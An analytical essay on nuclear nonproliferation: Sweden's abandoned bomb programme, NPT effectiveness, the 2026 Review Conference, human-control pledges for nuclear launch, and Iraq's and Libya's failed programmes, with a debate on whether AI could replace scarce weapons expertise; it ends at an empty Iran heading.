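Unlike South Korea, Sweden gave up the bomb without a formal ally. It was neutral and lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. For more than twenty years it worked on a programme that could have produced an arsenal, but in August 1968 it signed the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. Scholars who think norms restrain proliferation often cite Sweden because it seems to have changed its mind about what a respectable state should own.

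### From weapons research to renunciation

A few weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military leaders asked the national defence research agency, FOA, how the country might use the new technology. FOA reported in 1948 that the prospects were good. Sweden had capable scientists and large deposits of low-grade uranium ore. The government had already set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civil nuclear power, and in 1949 the two organisations divided the work. FOA would research weapons, while Atomenergi would build reactors and a reprocessing plant to supply plutonium. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a civil programme that parliament could easily have turned to weapons.

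Atomenergi chose heavy-water reactors because they run on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself. By 1955 FOA thought Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium, and its scientists planned for 100 tactical weapons. The commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, had publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954, mainly for use against an invading army.

Swedlund's report started a public debate that divided the governing Social Democrats. Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured a Swedish bomb. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, opposed it. In February 1956 Erlander persuaded the party board to postpone the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technical side, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson and a cabinet minister left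 the meeting in protest.

Sweden then made postponement its policy. In 1958 parliament gave FOA more money for "protection research", meant to help Sweden defend itself against a nuclear attack. In practice FOA also studied weapon designs and estimated their cost, so Sweden was clearly hedging. In a profile of Sweden for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bergenäs points out that the two kinds of research overlap so much that it is hard to say when work on a bomb stopped.

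Meanwhile the public turned against the bomb. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 per cent and opposition had risen to 69 per cent. Erlander had begun to have doubts by 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

Historians disagree about how close Sweden came to acquiring nuclear weapons. Cole (1996) writes in *Atomic Bombast* that everything was in place for a nuclear-armed Sweden by the late 1950s. Jonter finds that even in 1968 the country had no reprocessing plant, no supply of heavy water for weapons and no aircraft ready to carry a bomb. Jonter (2010) still judges, in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, that the programme could have produced weapons within a few years.

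### Why Sweden stopped

Tannenwald observes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology, and that nobody there thinks so any more. Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* includes Sweden among five cases and distinguishes three ways a norm can work. Leaders may come to believe that they should not have the bomb (persuasion), they may still want it but fear disapproval (conformity), or they may follow a country they admire (identification). If other states stopped objecting, a government that only conforms might reconsider, while a persuaded one would still abstain.

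The change in Swedish opinion is consistent with persuasion, but a poll cannot show whether people thought the bomb was wrong, dangerous or a waste of money. Erlander's own reason in 1961 was largely security. Most of the change also came before the NPT existed, which counts against the idea that Sweden gave in to an international norm. Sweden was helping to create the norm at the time. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted a Swedish proposal to investigate the conditions under which states would renounce nuclear weapons.

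Cost explains more about the armed forces' position. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear budget, while the air force worried about paying for its new fighter. By 1965 the commander-in-chief was calling the bomb a political matter and asking only for research money. Cole argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional defences and a nuclear force all at once. But FOA had warned in 1948 that the costs would be huge, so cost alone does not explain why support collapsed a decade later. It also does not explain why Sweden later campaigned for other countries to disarm.

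Party politics best explains the delay. Erlander needed to keep his party together, and postponing the decision let supporters keep preparing the technology and opponents keep organising. Thorsson held local meetings, and in 1958 a group of 21 authors, academics and church leaders started a national campaign. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the same outcome without Erlander's management. Yet divisions among the Social Democrats cannot explain why the Conservative Party and the military also dropped the idea.

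Expected American help may explain that. A 1960 US National Security Council document stated that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter has found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government, but the military command seems to have believed that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026) describes secret American assurances that included nuclear guarantees, but it cites no document for them, so Jonter's more cautious account is safer. An unspoken guarantee would still have mattered if Swedish officers believed in it, though it cannot explain why Thorsson and others had opposed the bomb from the start.

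The United States also applied pressure, mostly through technology, as it later did in South Korea. It let Sweden buy and build American missile systems, which gave Washington influence over Swedish policy. At the end of the 1950s it cut the price of enriched uranium, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. This made light-water reactors cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water design. Sweden switched to light-water reactors for commercial reasons, and because weapons-grade material is harder to get from their spent fuel, its civil nuclear industry was no longer a convenient route to a bomb.

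Sweden also had a security reason to abstain that did not depend on Washington. According to Cole, the Soviet Union warned that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make their country a more likely target. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the security benefit *B* was smaller than Swedlund had thought.

These changes overlapped between about 1957 and 1965, so one case is not enough to determine how much each contributed. The norm is a more persuasive explanation for why Sweden has never restarted the programme. In January 2026, after a newspaper article called for a debate on Swedish nuclear weapons, a Novus poll found 17 per cent in favour of a national bomb and 68 per cent against, almost the same as in 1965. But Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and now has American protection, which may also reduce the demand for a bomb.

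### The norm against use

Tannenwald's "taboo" is mainly against using nuclear weapons, especially using them first, rather than owning them. She argues that deterrence cannot explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, since neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. She claims only that the taboo made use less likely, not that it explains every case. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises can follow this norm indefinitely without giving up any warheads. A state that secretly builds a bomb and never uses it breaks the norm against acquisition but not the norm against use.

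The norm against using nuclear weapons can still reduce a state's wish to acquire them. Swedlund wanted tactical weapons to use against an invasion, and a weapon that no government would dare to use on the battlefield would do little to stop one. A country without the bomb is also safer if its enemies feel unable to use theirs. But a state that wants a bomb only to deter attack may care very little about a norm that forbids striking first.

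Swedish policy in 2026 shows that attitudes to hosting nuclear weapons can change separately from attitudes to acquiring them. In February the defence minister said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime. Novus found that 41 per cent of Swedes supported hosting American weapons, more than twice the share who wanted a Swedish bomb.

### Whether the treaty restrains its members

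Very few members of the NPT have built a bomb, but the treaty may simply have attracted states that did not want one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports on 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Sweden had largely decided against the bomb before it signed, so membership probably changed little at first. South Korea ratified in 1975 under pressure from Canada while its weapons programme was still running. Elsewhere, one government may join and a later one may regret it but be unable to expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. A dataset records all of these states simply as members. Their intentions are hard to discover because a government that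 wants a bomb has good reason to deny it.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Each observation in their data was one country in one year. They used each state's measured characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that had similar characteristics and similar estimates, and ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire a weapon.

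Matching can correct only for what researchers have measured. A dataset would miss a fact like Erlander's private change of mind in 1961, and a researcher who missed it could credit the treaty with restraint that Sweden had already chosen. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested their result against such unmeasured influences and found that only a very large one would reverse it. A smaller one could still account for part of the gap. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks the question may be impossible to settle with this kind of data.

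*Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) suggests why the treaty might restrain even a state tempted to build a bomb. Governments are unsure whether other members will keep their word, so they judge by past compliance. They become more willing to comply after a long period with few violations, and more likely to cheat when cheating is widespread. The book supports this with Japan's repeated consideration of a bomb and with statistical tests on members' weapons programmes. If this is right, the treaty's past success helps to sustain it, but several violations close together could do more damage than the same number spread over decades.

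### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it, and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his eight-page draft forward for adoption. He said he could see there was no consensus, so no single state had blocked it (Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

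The main obstacle was Iran, which the United States and Israel had been bombing since 28 February. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute* reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran in the document for failing to meet its obligations. Iran objected to being singled out and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The final draft included a clause barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons, but no condemnation of the attacks. Viet called the clause "a very important reason" for the failure.

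Analysts disagree about how much else was wrong. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament, and reports that several countries were prepared to obstruct a deal. The drafts give Chatham House's view some support. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February.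 Even with agreement on Iran, the document would therefore have avoided several of the hardest questions.

The conference also did nothing about AI and nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) notes. The United States, Russia and France were aware of the issue, since their national reports to the conference all discussed human control of nuclear weapons.

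The NPT still binds its members after a review conference fails. Members leaving would be a better sign of trouble. Hultman, Andersson Sundén and Norris (2026), in *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?*, point to a recent precedent. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing their security. Poland's prime minister has since indicated that his country might consider nuclear weapons. However, most other weapons treaties have lost no members, and a state would risk far heavier penalties for leaving the NPT than for leaving the mine ban.

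### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for the 2022 Review Conference to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the information that leaders receive as well as the launch itself. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed a narrower principle, the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that this understanding is not binding.

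Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements that governments had made by July 2026.

| State | Recent statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Joint paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use |
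| France | National report, 2026 | Repeats the 2022 commitment |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement, with oversight by the country's leaders |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Human control of weapons systems and ultimate human responsibility |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |
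| Israel, North Korea | None listed | |

Pakistan was responding to General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. Such resolutions do not bind states, but this one led governments to state their positions. In its reply, Russia accepted human control as an important limit but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed a document from a 2024 summit in South Korea that called for human control of nuclear use. But Shanahan notes that the United States cut similar language from a draft of its own declaration on military AI before the final version.

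Russia has a point about definitions. In American military usage, a human "in the loop" must select and authorise each target, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about what states mean by either term. Most of these statements also do not specify which human must be in control, so a field commander with delegated authority to fire would satisfy them. The American one, however, refers specifically to the president's decisions.

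The promises are also hard to check. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do this so that they could process information faster. A state can use software that only analyses information without breaking a promise about launch decisions, but the software could affect what leaders believe when they decide whether to launch.

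### Whether automation weakens the norm

One argument is that a nuclear state breaks faith with other members of the NPT by automating its launch system. Automation suggests that the state plans to keep its weapons, and keep them ready to fire, despite its promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members may then feel less bound by their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Resentment over slow disarmament and concern about AI are both well documented. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning from the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto that AI could leave leaders less time to calm a crisis. But Fausto was warning about accidental war, which a government can worry about without wanting a bomb. The NPT also has no rule on how a nuclear state launches its weapons, so automation would at most go against the spirit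 of the treaty.

The claim that resentment leads to a weapons programme is conjecture. *Signing Away the Bomb* shows that members respond to cheating by other members, which is different from a failure to disarm. Sweden's record suggests otherwise. According to Bergenäs, Sweden doubted during the treaty negotiations that the nuclear powers would disarm. Sweden, West Germany and Italy insisted on the treaty's withdrawal clause. Sweden then signed the treaty and has remained a member for more than half a century.

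Sweden does provide evidence of a weaker link. When Erlander persuaded his party to wait in 1956, one of his two arguments was that the superpowers were negotiating over disarmament. A leader who wanted to postpone a decision today would find that argument harder to make, because New START has expired and no successor has been agreed. Visible automation of the large arsenals might make it harder still, though nobody knows whether that would change a government's decision.

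Another argument is that the promises of human control could weaken the norm. If the only rule is that a human must decide, an arsenal under human supervision may begin to look acceptable. A new nuclear state could make the same promise on its first day and present itself as responsible.

Parts of this are documented. The 2022 joint paper is titled *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have centred on keeping a human in the loop. India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, now use much the same language as the five states whose weapons the treaty recognises. The claims that this has won them acceptance, or that it would encourage another state to build a bomb, are conjecture.

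Sweden also offers a precedent for limited rules that did not make the bomb respectable. It proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in January 1957, and Swedish support for acquiring the bomb fell sharply over the next eight years. The moratorium was part of a wider campaign for disarmament. Hultman and colleagues cite research finding that norms survive challenges better when they belong to a larger group of related rules. A promise of human control is therefore less likely to legitimise nuclear arsenals if governments negotiate it alongside limits on the weapons themselves.

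## Iraq and Libya: cost, skill and what AI can replace

Sweden could have built a bomb and decided against it. Iraq and Libya wanted one for decades and had oil money to pay for it, but neither succeeded. They could buy equipment and documents, but they had too few people who could use them and too few officials who could manage the work. AI might have supplied some of the missing expertise, though it would have helped less with management.

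### Iraq before 1991

Saddam Hussein committed Iraq to a dedicated weapons programme after Israel bombed its unfinished Osiraq reactor in 1981. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, puts the cost at $1 billion over ten years. When the Gulf War stopped the work in 1991, Iraq had large, well-equipped secret plants but had made no weapons-grade uranium.

Saddam seldom knew how Iraq's nuclear programme was going. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) draws on archives and fieldwork to describe competing agencies whose scientists spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they were clearly going to miss the date, and they eventually blamed an agency led by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam then put Kamel in charge of the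 whole programme.

Kamel set deadlines that the engineers could not meet. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the team building gas centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), how long the first would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and a costly part cracked on its first test run. According to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's work, Kamel also abruptly dropped the enrichment method that Iraq had been developing and switched to centrifuges. He bought from black-market suppliers to make up the lost time, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny.

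Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how much harm Kamel did. Hymans argues that Kamel's bullying destroyed the scientists' motivation, and that by 1991 they were too exhausted and divided to use the equipment they had. Braut-Hegghammer finds that the regime mostly left the scientists to manage themselves, and that Kamel never carried out his threat to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays. In her account, the programme had begun to make progress after the reorganisation, and Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

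Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, objects to simply assuming away the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam went to war without waiting for a bomb, and during the war the regime kept its top nuclear workers in their plants as human shields. Hymans concludes that Saddam had more or less given up on them. But just after the invasion, Iraq also started a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel it already had, and a leader who had lost all interest would hardly have allowed that. The crash programme stalled too. The evidence that Iraq's nuclear programme was slow and badly run is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could never have succeeded.

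### Libya's purchases

Libya tried to buy the nuclear technology it could not make. Its main supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold such technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies and middlemen. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes these dealings. When Khan first offered centrifuge technology in January 1984, a senior Libyan official judged it too demanding for the country's industry, and Libya turned it down. Libya bought information from Khan a few years later but thought it poor value for money.

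In 1995 Libya went back to the network. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in October 2000 it completed its first successful test of a single machine. By April 2002 it had partly installed several groups of machines but had finished none. It had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a second type. Parts for these started to arrive in large numbers in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a complete machine from them.

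The network also supplied documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had done anything with them, and concluded that the country could not design or make the components. The case suggests that information is not always the main thing a would-be nuclear state lacks.

Braut-Hegghammer attributes the failure to the weakness of the Libyan state, much of which Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled in the 1970s. Scientists often did not turn up for work, and the regime could not simply dismiss them because it had so few. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977. Technicians left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet-supplied research reactor.

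Libya's leaders seem not to have understood how badly the programme was doing. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes interviews from 2005 and 2006 in which the programme's last head and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both estimated that Libya had been five years from a weapon when it gave up in December 2003. Other officials in the same interviews said that it had not been much of a programme. The two men may have wanted to make the concession look larger than it was.

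American intelligence made a similar mistake about Libya. In 1999 analysts estimated that Libya could have a weapon by 2015, and in 2001, after learning more about its foreign suppliers, they moved the date to 2007. A US government commission found in *Case Study*, the chapter on Libya in its 2005 report, that analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought but often equated buying equipment with being able to use it. An analyst who counted a government's access to AI models as nuclear expertise could make the same error.

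### What a small programme costs

George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote in a 2007 memoir that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power. Hymans contrasts this with Iraq's programme, which cost about a billion dollars in the 1980s and did not produce a bomb. But Tenet was describing what a buyer could get on the market of the time, whereas Iraq's figure is government spending on a failed programme and does not show what a finished bomb would have cost.

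Libya had bought the goods, but its program still went wrong, mostly for reasons that Tenet's price leaves out. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis (2013) points out that a state needs more than fissile material and the plants to process it. It also needs several kinds of scientist and engineer, somewhere to build and test a device, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A government can buy some of these quickly, but it may need decades to train a workforce or build a competent civil service. Neither figure covers the cost of foreign sanctions, or of guarding and commanding an arsenal afterwards.

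Hymans finds that the states that failed to build a bomb had, on average, considerably higher income per person when they started than the states that succeeded. China built one while it was poor and recovering from famine. Its project leader, General Nie Rongzhen, protected the scientists from political interference and valued expertise over loyalty, which was unusual in Mao's China. The project took nine years instead of the planned twelve. Hymans argues that if it had taken all twelve, the Cultural Revolution of 1966 would have disrupted it, and China might have gone another decade without a bomb.

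### Why programmes have taken longer

Seven states started dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Ten have started since, but only three succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Hymans counted Iran as undecided in 2012. Leaving Iran aside, if the start date made no difference to a project's chances, the probability that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be about one in a hundred. The lower success rate since 1970 is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, even with so few cases.

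Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to management. The early projects were mainly in developed countries, where officials were used to letting experts control their own work. Later projects were mostly in developing countries, where leaders found it easy to interfere in technical decisions, and those who badly wanted a bomb interfered more. Hymans gives the NPT less credit because its export controls and inspections were weak until the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began.

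But the figures cover only states that tried to build nuclear weapons. Sweden, West Germany and other countries with strong institutions dropped out, some because an ally protected or pressured them, so the states still trying after 1970 were on average less capable. The 17-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long South Korea would need today. Hymans's argument also has exceptions, such as North Korea. It is a poor dictatorship, and its first test in 2006 was close to a failure, but it now has a nuclear arsenal.

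The findings of R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, at first seem to contradict this. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In a 2014 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with what a basic centrifuge requires. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently, and most, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that policies aimed at technology may no longer be enough and that governments should turn their attention to why states want the bomb.

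Kemp and Hymans agree more than their conclusions suggest. Kemp says that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries that their own institutions held back. He adds that technology controls can make such problems worse, which is a reason to keep the controls. His evidence also covers only one technology, and a state with a working centrifuge must still build a large enrichment plant and then a weapon. Together, the two accounts suggest that few states have nuclear weapons partly because the countries that could most easily build a bomb have mostly not wanted one, while several that badly wanted one ran their programmes poorly. If so, AI that made up for bad management or scarce skill would matter most in the second group.

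### Tacit knowledge

Iraq and Libya lacked, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to the bomb, contrasting tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols and that perhaps nobody can.

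MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a bomb. If all the designers retired without training successors, they suggest, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have the documents but would have to rediscover much of the work. A state building its first bomb without help from an experienced country is in a similar position.

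They described one of their main examples in an article for The Independent. At the start of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, physicists thought the hard part would be producing the fissile material. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

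An American experiment in the 1960s somewhat supports the opposite view. The Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* indicates. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy does not protect the basic physics very well. But the physicists worked only on paper. They did not have to produce fissile material or manufacture anything, and practical skill matters most at those stages. Designers' memories are also imperfect evidence, since people who have spent a career on a craft may overestimate how hard they are to replace.

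### The dispute over AI

Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects AI to make little overall difference to proliferation. In his account, access to a technology is only the first of four stages. A state must then put the technology to use, which takes skill and a suitable industrial base, and fit it into an existing programme, which takes competent management. Finally, other states react, for example with tighter export controls or sabotage. A technology can fail to help at any stage, and Montgomery thinks other states' reactions usually cancel much of the remaining effect.

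Montgomery tests this on the Khan network, which he chose because it should have been an easy case for the opposite view, since Khan was a willing seller of technology designed for enriching uranium. But the plans were incomplete and did not explain the engineers' reasoning. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete a centrifuge based on Khan's stolen plans, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two years on average. The network's customers also used the same parts, so once intelligence agencies had penetrated the network, they knew what to look for. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and had the ship stopped on its way to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed proliferation overall.

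That conclusion depends on what the customers would have done otherwise. It is plausible for Pakistan, which had abandoned a simpler design of its own for Khan's plans. It is less convincing for Libya, which had tried for about ten years to build a centrifuge with a foreign expert's help and failed. Montgomery also accepts that Khan's designs probably helped North Korea enlarge its arsenal, although its first test used plutonium and did not rely on them.

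Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that AI differs from the hardware in Montgomery's cases. Centrifuge technology was rare and specialised, so a state that acquired it had to find people who understood it. General-purpose AI is already widely used commercially, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. They give the example of Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their models good at all of science and engineering, so the models' weapons-relevant skills improve even if no one intends it.

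Allison and Herzog's most important claim is that AI can stand in for scarce experts. A model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals might guide less experienced staff through work that used to need a specialist, and so transfer some of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought only people could pass on. In the worst case, they write, the best systems may rival weapon design teams within a few years. They add that a government once put off by the difficulty may come to see a bomb as feasible.

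Montgomery says little about this possibility. His examples of AI concern making prototypes faster, finding secret plants and spreading disinformation, and none involves a model that answers an engineer's questions. His evidence about AI is also old for a fast-moving field. For example, he cites a pilot study from 2021 in which software searched news articles for signs of proliferation and missed known cases. His argument about institutions is less dated because it is more about governments than about technology.

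Whether AI can replace tacit knowledge depends on why nobody wrote it down. Some of it is undocumented only because experts never needed to explain it, or because it was secret. A model that reasons well about physics and engineering could work some of this out, much as the Livermore physicists did. Other skills depend on handling materials and noticing when something looks or sounds wrong. A model can suggest what to check, but somebody still has to do the work, make mistakes and learn from them. The comparison with Ukraine is weak on this point because drones are cheap and a pilot who crashes one can try again the same day, whereas Obeidi's team broke an expensive part that it could not quickly replace.

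AI would probably also have helped Iraq more than Libya. Iraq had trained scientists and good equipment, and its engineers might well have solved some problems faster with an expert adviser. Libya's technicians could not rely on the electricity supply. This suggests that the states to watch are those with a reasonable industrial base but too few specialists.

AI could even have helped with some of Iraq's management problems, though nobody has tested this. If Saddam had had a model check the scientists' 1985 promise, he might have learned much sooner that it was vague. A smaller team would also have had fewer rivalries and fewer people to intimidate. But a ruler who punishes bad news could also ignore it from a computer, and Kamel would have had the same reasons to mislead Saddam.

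Relying on AI could also expose a programme, as relying on Khan did. An engineer who queries a foreign company's model leaves records that the company can search. A state could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, so the risk of exposure depends partly on how good freely downloadable models are.

### What tests of AI models measure

Allison and Herzog report that models as early as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, showed some potential to help with weapons of mass destruction. Companies have difficulty measuring this potential in the nuclear field because much of the information a good test would need is secret, so they need help from governments.

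In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced the result of one such project, a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for maintaining US warheads. The classifier is software that sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It has to catch people who want help with a weapon without blocking students and power engineers. It was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests, but that figure does not measure how useful the model's answers would have been to a weapons programme. The classifier also protects only Anthropic's own services.

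The NNSA has also tested Anthropic's models directly. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with that model in May 2025, that it did not publish the results of those tests. It has good reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help a weapons programme. But this means outsiders cannot use the tests to settle Montgomery's dispute with Allison and Herzog.

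Even full results would answer only part of the question, because a model may answer questions about nuclear science very well without making an inexperienced team much more capable. A better experiment would give similar teams the same difficult engineering project, on a harmless subject, and let only some of them use AI. It would have to last for months, because many of the problems in Iraq and Libya appeared only when people tried to make equipment work together.

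### 3D printing

Similar claims are made about 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, which builds objects in layers from a digital file. Allison and Herzog think it could reduce a weapons programme's need for conspicuous factories and help the programme evade export controls, since a file is easier to send abroad than a machine part.

Montgomery is doubtful. Printers are slow and have trouble with large parts, people still have to do much of the preparation and finishing by hand, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about conventional ones. Using the printers well takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Governments already control the export of some of the materials. Printing the parts would also do little to hide an enrichment plant, which gives off the same heat however its machines were made.

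The evidence so far favours Montgomery, though it is thin. He cites a 2017 study that found no sign that 3D printing had increased the risk of proliferation. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, lists 3D printing among technologies that could open new routes to a bomb but notes that this has not happened yet. Both are expert reviews rather than experiments, and they could have missed a state that was printing parts in secret. Montgomery thinks advanced nuclear states are likely to benefit first, because American weapons laboratories have already had some success printing radioactive metals.

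AI could weaken one of Montgomery's objections, that 3D printing requires tacit knowledge, if a model can guide an inexperienced operator through printing a difficult part. Allison and Herzog expect AI and 3D printing to reinforce each other in this way. That is reasonable, but they give no example of it happening.

### Where AI could save time

Allison and Herzog expect AI to shorten design work quickly, but they accept that the supply of material and the laws of physics "impose hard stops". They include such a limit in their mathematical model of the race between hiding and finding a programme. The table applies this distinction to the main parts of a programme.

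| Part of a programme | What AI might speed up | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Finding and explaining published science, advising staff where specialists are scarce | Practice with real equipment |
| Design | Calculation, simulation and checking for errors | Confirming that a design works in practice |
| Fissile material | Planning and diagnosing faults | Raw material, construction, electricity and the time a plant must run |
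| Manufacturing | Planning the work and controlling its quality | Suitable machines, materials and skilled hands |
| Management | Tracking progress and spotting unrealistic promises | Leaders who will listen and staff who will cooperate |

Saving time on one part of a weapons programme may not produce a bomb any sooner. If design takes two years of a ten-year programme, AI that did it instantly would save two years at most, and nothing if the engineers could have finished the design while waiting for fissile material, as often happens. Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium after ten years, so a perfect weapon design would not have given it a bomb. AI that helped to build and run an enrichment plant would therefore matter far more than AI that helped to design a warhead.

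AI might affect the number of attempts sooner than the number of successes. A government decides whether to start a programme based on what it expects the work to involve, and both Saddam and Gaddafi's officials were too optimistic. A leader who believed AI had made the bomb easy could start a programme that then failed for the same reasons as earlier ones. Other states would have to decide how to respond long before they knew it was failing. American analysts still thought Libya could have a bomb by 2007 at a time when, as inspectors later found, much of its equipment was in its original packing crates.

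## Iran: detection, sanctions and attack

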